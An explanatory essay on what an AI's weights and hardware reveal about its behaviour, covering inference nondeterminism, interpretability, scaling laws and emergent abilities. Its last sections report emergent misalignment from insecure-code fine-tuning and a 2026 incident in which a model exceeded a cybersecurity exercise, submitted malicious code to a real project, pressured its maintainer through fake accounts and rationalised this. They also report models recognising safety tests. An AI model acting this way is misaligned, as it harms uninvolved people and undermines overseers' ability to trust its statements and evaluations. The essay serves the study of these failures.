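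## What does full knowledge of an AI's hardware and weights settle?

Suppose an engineer has the complete circuit diagram of a computer and a copy of the language model it runs. The model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, so they take up 140 gigabytes. She can learn quite a lot from the diagram and the weights before she sees the model answer a question.

### Limits, copies and missing ingredients

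To produce a token, the computer has to read all the weights from memory. If its memory can deliver 3.5 trillion bytes a second, one reading takes 0.04 seconds, so the model can make at most 25 passes a second for a single customer, whatever the customer asks. Companies process many customers' requests together so that one reading of the weights serves them all.

The size of the weights also limits what the model can have memorised. If it learned from 15 trillion tokens, as the largest version of Meta's first Llama 3 models did, its training text came to about 60,000 gigabytes. The best compression programs shrink ordinary text roughly tenfold, which would still leave about 6,000 gigabytes, more than the weights can hold. The model therefore cannot have stored all the text word for word, although it may have stored some passages. The size of the weights also limits how quickly a thief could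 copy them. Sending them uncompressed over a connection that carries a billion bits a second would take nearly 19 minutes.

Anyone with the weights can make a perfect copy of the model, which nobody can do with a brain. Researchers can save a model in the middle of a task, start a thousand copies from that point and change one thing in each.

Finally, the engineer can rule out any hidden source of information. If the company fixed the weights in March and the model outputs the correct score of a football match played in June, then either the score was in its input, perhaps from a web search, or the answer was a lucky guess.

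### Why the same question can get different answers

Exact replay is possible in principle, but AI companies often don't provide it to customers. Most services have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers asked a large open model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

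Rounding is part of the explanation, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip and got the same bits every time, even though many people had assumed that the chip's processors finish in an unpredictable order and so add numbers in a different order each time.

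The main cause turned out to be variation in how many customers' requests a server handles together. That number depends on how busy the server is, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that this affects nearly all such services, including those that don't use graphics chips. The arithmetic is deterministic, but it depends partly on the batch size, which the customer can't see or control.

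Once a tiny numerical difference has changed one token, the two answers can diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially bad in models that reason at length, because a difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought. The number and type of chips can also change the answers.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed the software, and in one speed test a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

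Full knowledge of an AI's hardware and weights makes its output repeatable, which helps researchers reproduce a fault or check that one particular change caused it. But they still have to run the model to find out what it will output, and they have to run it again for each new prompt, even if only one word has changed.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Running a system also doesn't explain how it works, even if the person running it can record everything that happens inside. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An earlier project had dissolved the casing of a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors are connected. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and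 Pitfall.

Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were an animal's behaviours and studied the chip with standard neuroscience methods. They could judge the results because engineers already know how the chip works. One part fetches an instruction from memory, another decodes it, and the decoded signals switch on other parts, such as registers that hold numbers and circuits that add them. The adding circuits are made of gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method should have brought the researchers closer to this description.

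They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which that game happened to need and the others didn't. A careless researcher might mistake them for transistors specialized for a particular game, such as Donkey Kong.

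The other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" | There is one physical type |
| Comparing switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong relationship | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
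| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | They are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some correct links between parts | It missed others, such as the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Summarising all the activity with six signals | Signals that match the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

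Jonas and Kording had complete data and could predict the chip perfectly by simulating it, so a lack of data cannot explain the failure. They failed because they wanted to explain the chip in terms of modules and what each module does, but their methods described individual transistors and statistical relationships. They also recorded the chip only while it started the games, when it was doing many things at once. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

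The experiment shows that having all the data on a chip is different from knowing what to look for in it. Someone might still work out the chip from its wiring. For example, a patient engineer who suspected that it contained adders could look for them and test the idea.

### How a small network adds

A trained neural network is a harder case than the chip because it has no designer's plan to compare with. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find the procedure that training left in the weights.

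Its clearest success is a 2023 paper by Neel Nanda and colleagues that explains how a small transformer works. The network had one layer, and its task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but nearly all the rest wrong. After thousands more rounds of training on the same examples, it also got almost all the other pairs right.

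Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as positions on a dial. On a clock, going 5 hours on from 9 leads to 2, because the hand wraps round by itself. The network does the same with sines and cosines. Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps:

1. The first matrix turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle of the network multiplies these together and combines them to get cos(w(a + b)), which equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)), which equals sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
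3. The last part gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here, that happens exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score. For the inputs 100 and 50, the score for 37 is cos(113w) = cos(2πk) = 1.

One dial would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the scores would be very close together. With k = 1, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. The network used five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

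The researchers found waves in the weights and also tested what happened when they removed individual frequencies from the network's calculations. Removing any of the five made the answers much worse, while removing the others did no harm. The explanation covers all 12,769 pairs, so a person who understands it can predict the network's answers with ordinary addition.

Studying a single operation, as Jonas and Kording had recommended for the chip, helped the researchers, as did knowing the right answers. But their explanation does not cover every network that can do the task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed later in 2023 that fairly small changes to the design can lead training to a different procedure for the same sums, so finding out how a network adds requires looking inside it, even when its answers are known to be correct.

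### Following one answer through a large model

A single unit in a large language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers instead look for *features*, patterns of activity across many units that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a rhyme. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features to trace how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers.

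Researchers trained a substitute for part of each layer of a language model. The substitute gives nearly the same outputs but uses 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. For one prompt, they then drew a graph of which features were active and how strongly each influenced the next. They removed the least important connections and grouped similar features by hand. To check the result, they strengthened or weakened the features in the original model and watched what happened to the answer.

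When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers predicted what the change would do before making it.

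They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. The NAND adder uses that method, but the graph showed that the model had not. It had learned to explain sums from people's explanations, separately from learning to do them.

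The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of what the model did. Even after pruning, the graphs often had hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers as writing that a faithful description of the mechanisms seems to need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in fairly simple contexts.

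One way round this is to train networks that are easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights were zero. For simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a program, the parts responsible were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar quality. Some were small enough to check by hand. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models with the same ability, so the approach doesn't yet help with the systems people use.

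As of 2026, researchers can explain small networks completely, but they can explain only part of how a large network produces a particular answer. They still rely mostly on testing to predict how a leading model will behave over a long task.

### Forecasting from the recipe

Researchers can also try to predict a model's behavior from its number of weights, the amount of text it was trained on and the training method. This works very well for one quantity, the *loss*, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−1.94, or about one in seven.

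In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94. With ten times as many weights and the same text, it gives about 1.89. Other researchers later corrected the constants, but developers have used formulas of this type, called *scaling laws*, to decide how to spend enormous sums. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

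Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, conclude that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, though simple ones sometimes break down. The loss these laws forecast is an average over all kinds of text, and very few tokens on the internet are the answers to sums. Even an accurately forecast fall from 1.94 to 1.89 is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model has learned to add.

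Training is also extremely sensitive to small changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen changed a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰. The trained network differed from the original as much as one trained from completely new random weights. Such networks usually reach similar overall accuracy but make different mistakes, so someone who knows the training procedure can predict a network's overall accuracy much better than any particular answer.

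Havlík takes the difficulty of deriving neural networks' abilities from their neurons as a sign that they are a new class of emergent systems. He contrasts them with Turing machines, whose execution he calls fully predictable. This contrast is too strong, because people can also trace every step of a network with fixed weights, which he accepts is deterministic in theory, and Turing machines can be impossible to predict in general.

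### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. One example, which Krakauer and colleagues repeat, was adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

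Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of measure could create such jumps. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model has the same chance, p, of getting each one right. It then gets the whole sum right with probability p³:

| Weights | Whole sums right | Implied share of digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
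| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The last column rises quickly but starts above zero, and measuring accuracy on individual digits could have shown progress even in the smallest model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them in a similar way.

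This explained many of the jumps but not all of them. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with smoother measures, models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. The network that learned to add on a dial shows how both sides can be partly right. Its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly, but Nanda and colleagues measured the dial procedure directly and found that it had been growing gradually for thousands of rounds before that.

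A measure that changes smoothly with a model's size doesn't necessarily predict whether the whole answer will be right, which is often what people care about. In 2024 Schaeffer and colleagues showed why results on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. The model's choice depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, and the probabilities of the wrong options change less regularly with size. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues examined published results and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple trend only 39% of the time.

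Charlie Snell and colleagues made some progress in 2024, showing that if researchers first give small models extra training on a task, performance on that task begins to improve at a smaller model size. In their best cases, this let them forecast when models without the extra training would start to improve, using models trained with as little as a quarter of the computing. That is useful warning, but the fourfold range is far short of the ten-thousandfold range over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss.

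### A lesson in bad code

Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They asked the resulting model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers.

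This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. It almost disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same in both sets of examples, so the insecure code alone did not cause the effect. The sets differed in whether supplying the code looked like a betrayal of the user.

Betley and colleagues knew every example they had used, and they found a weaker version of the effect in a model whose weights anyone can download. Yet they discovered it by accident. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising each item on a list of possible results would be. The list included the real results, which the researchers rated as very surprising.

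Looking inside the model later helped explain the result. In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared features before and after this kind of training. One feature that had become more active normally responds to text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in an ordinary model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in a misaligned one reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed the change. The original training had apparently strengthened a general type of character that the model had already learned from books and websites. Developers can now watch for that feature, but only because it has been identified.

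### When conduct and answers disagree

Someone who can't read a model's future conduct from its weights may not be able to learn about it by asking the model either. Tests in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, gave a serious reason for doubt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was given a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

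In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic had the model's weights and had supervised its training, but according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the conduct was discovered because AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers.

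The model had described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) tested how much this mattered by recreating the situation in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone real.

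After about four additions, the model more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. After 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When the investigators also added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models.

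Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". It often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated, and did so more often than less capable models. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the investigators found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They suspect that training had favoured finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this.

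A simpler possibility is that questions and unfinished tasks are different inputs, and training shaped the model's responses to each somewhat separately. The investigators similarly suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Either way, the model's answers predicted its actions poorly. Much of the evidence also consists of the model's own written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its actions, as the smaller example of adding 36 and 59 showed.

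They then tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in between 0% and 8%. The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included the statement that the results from its tools were fake.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, with rates of 1% or less. But they also recognised much more often that they were taking a safety test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is due to the newer models being safer and how much to their recognising the test. Repeating the same exercises would not settle this. The researchers say they are working on simulations that a model would find harder to tell from a real task.
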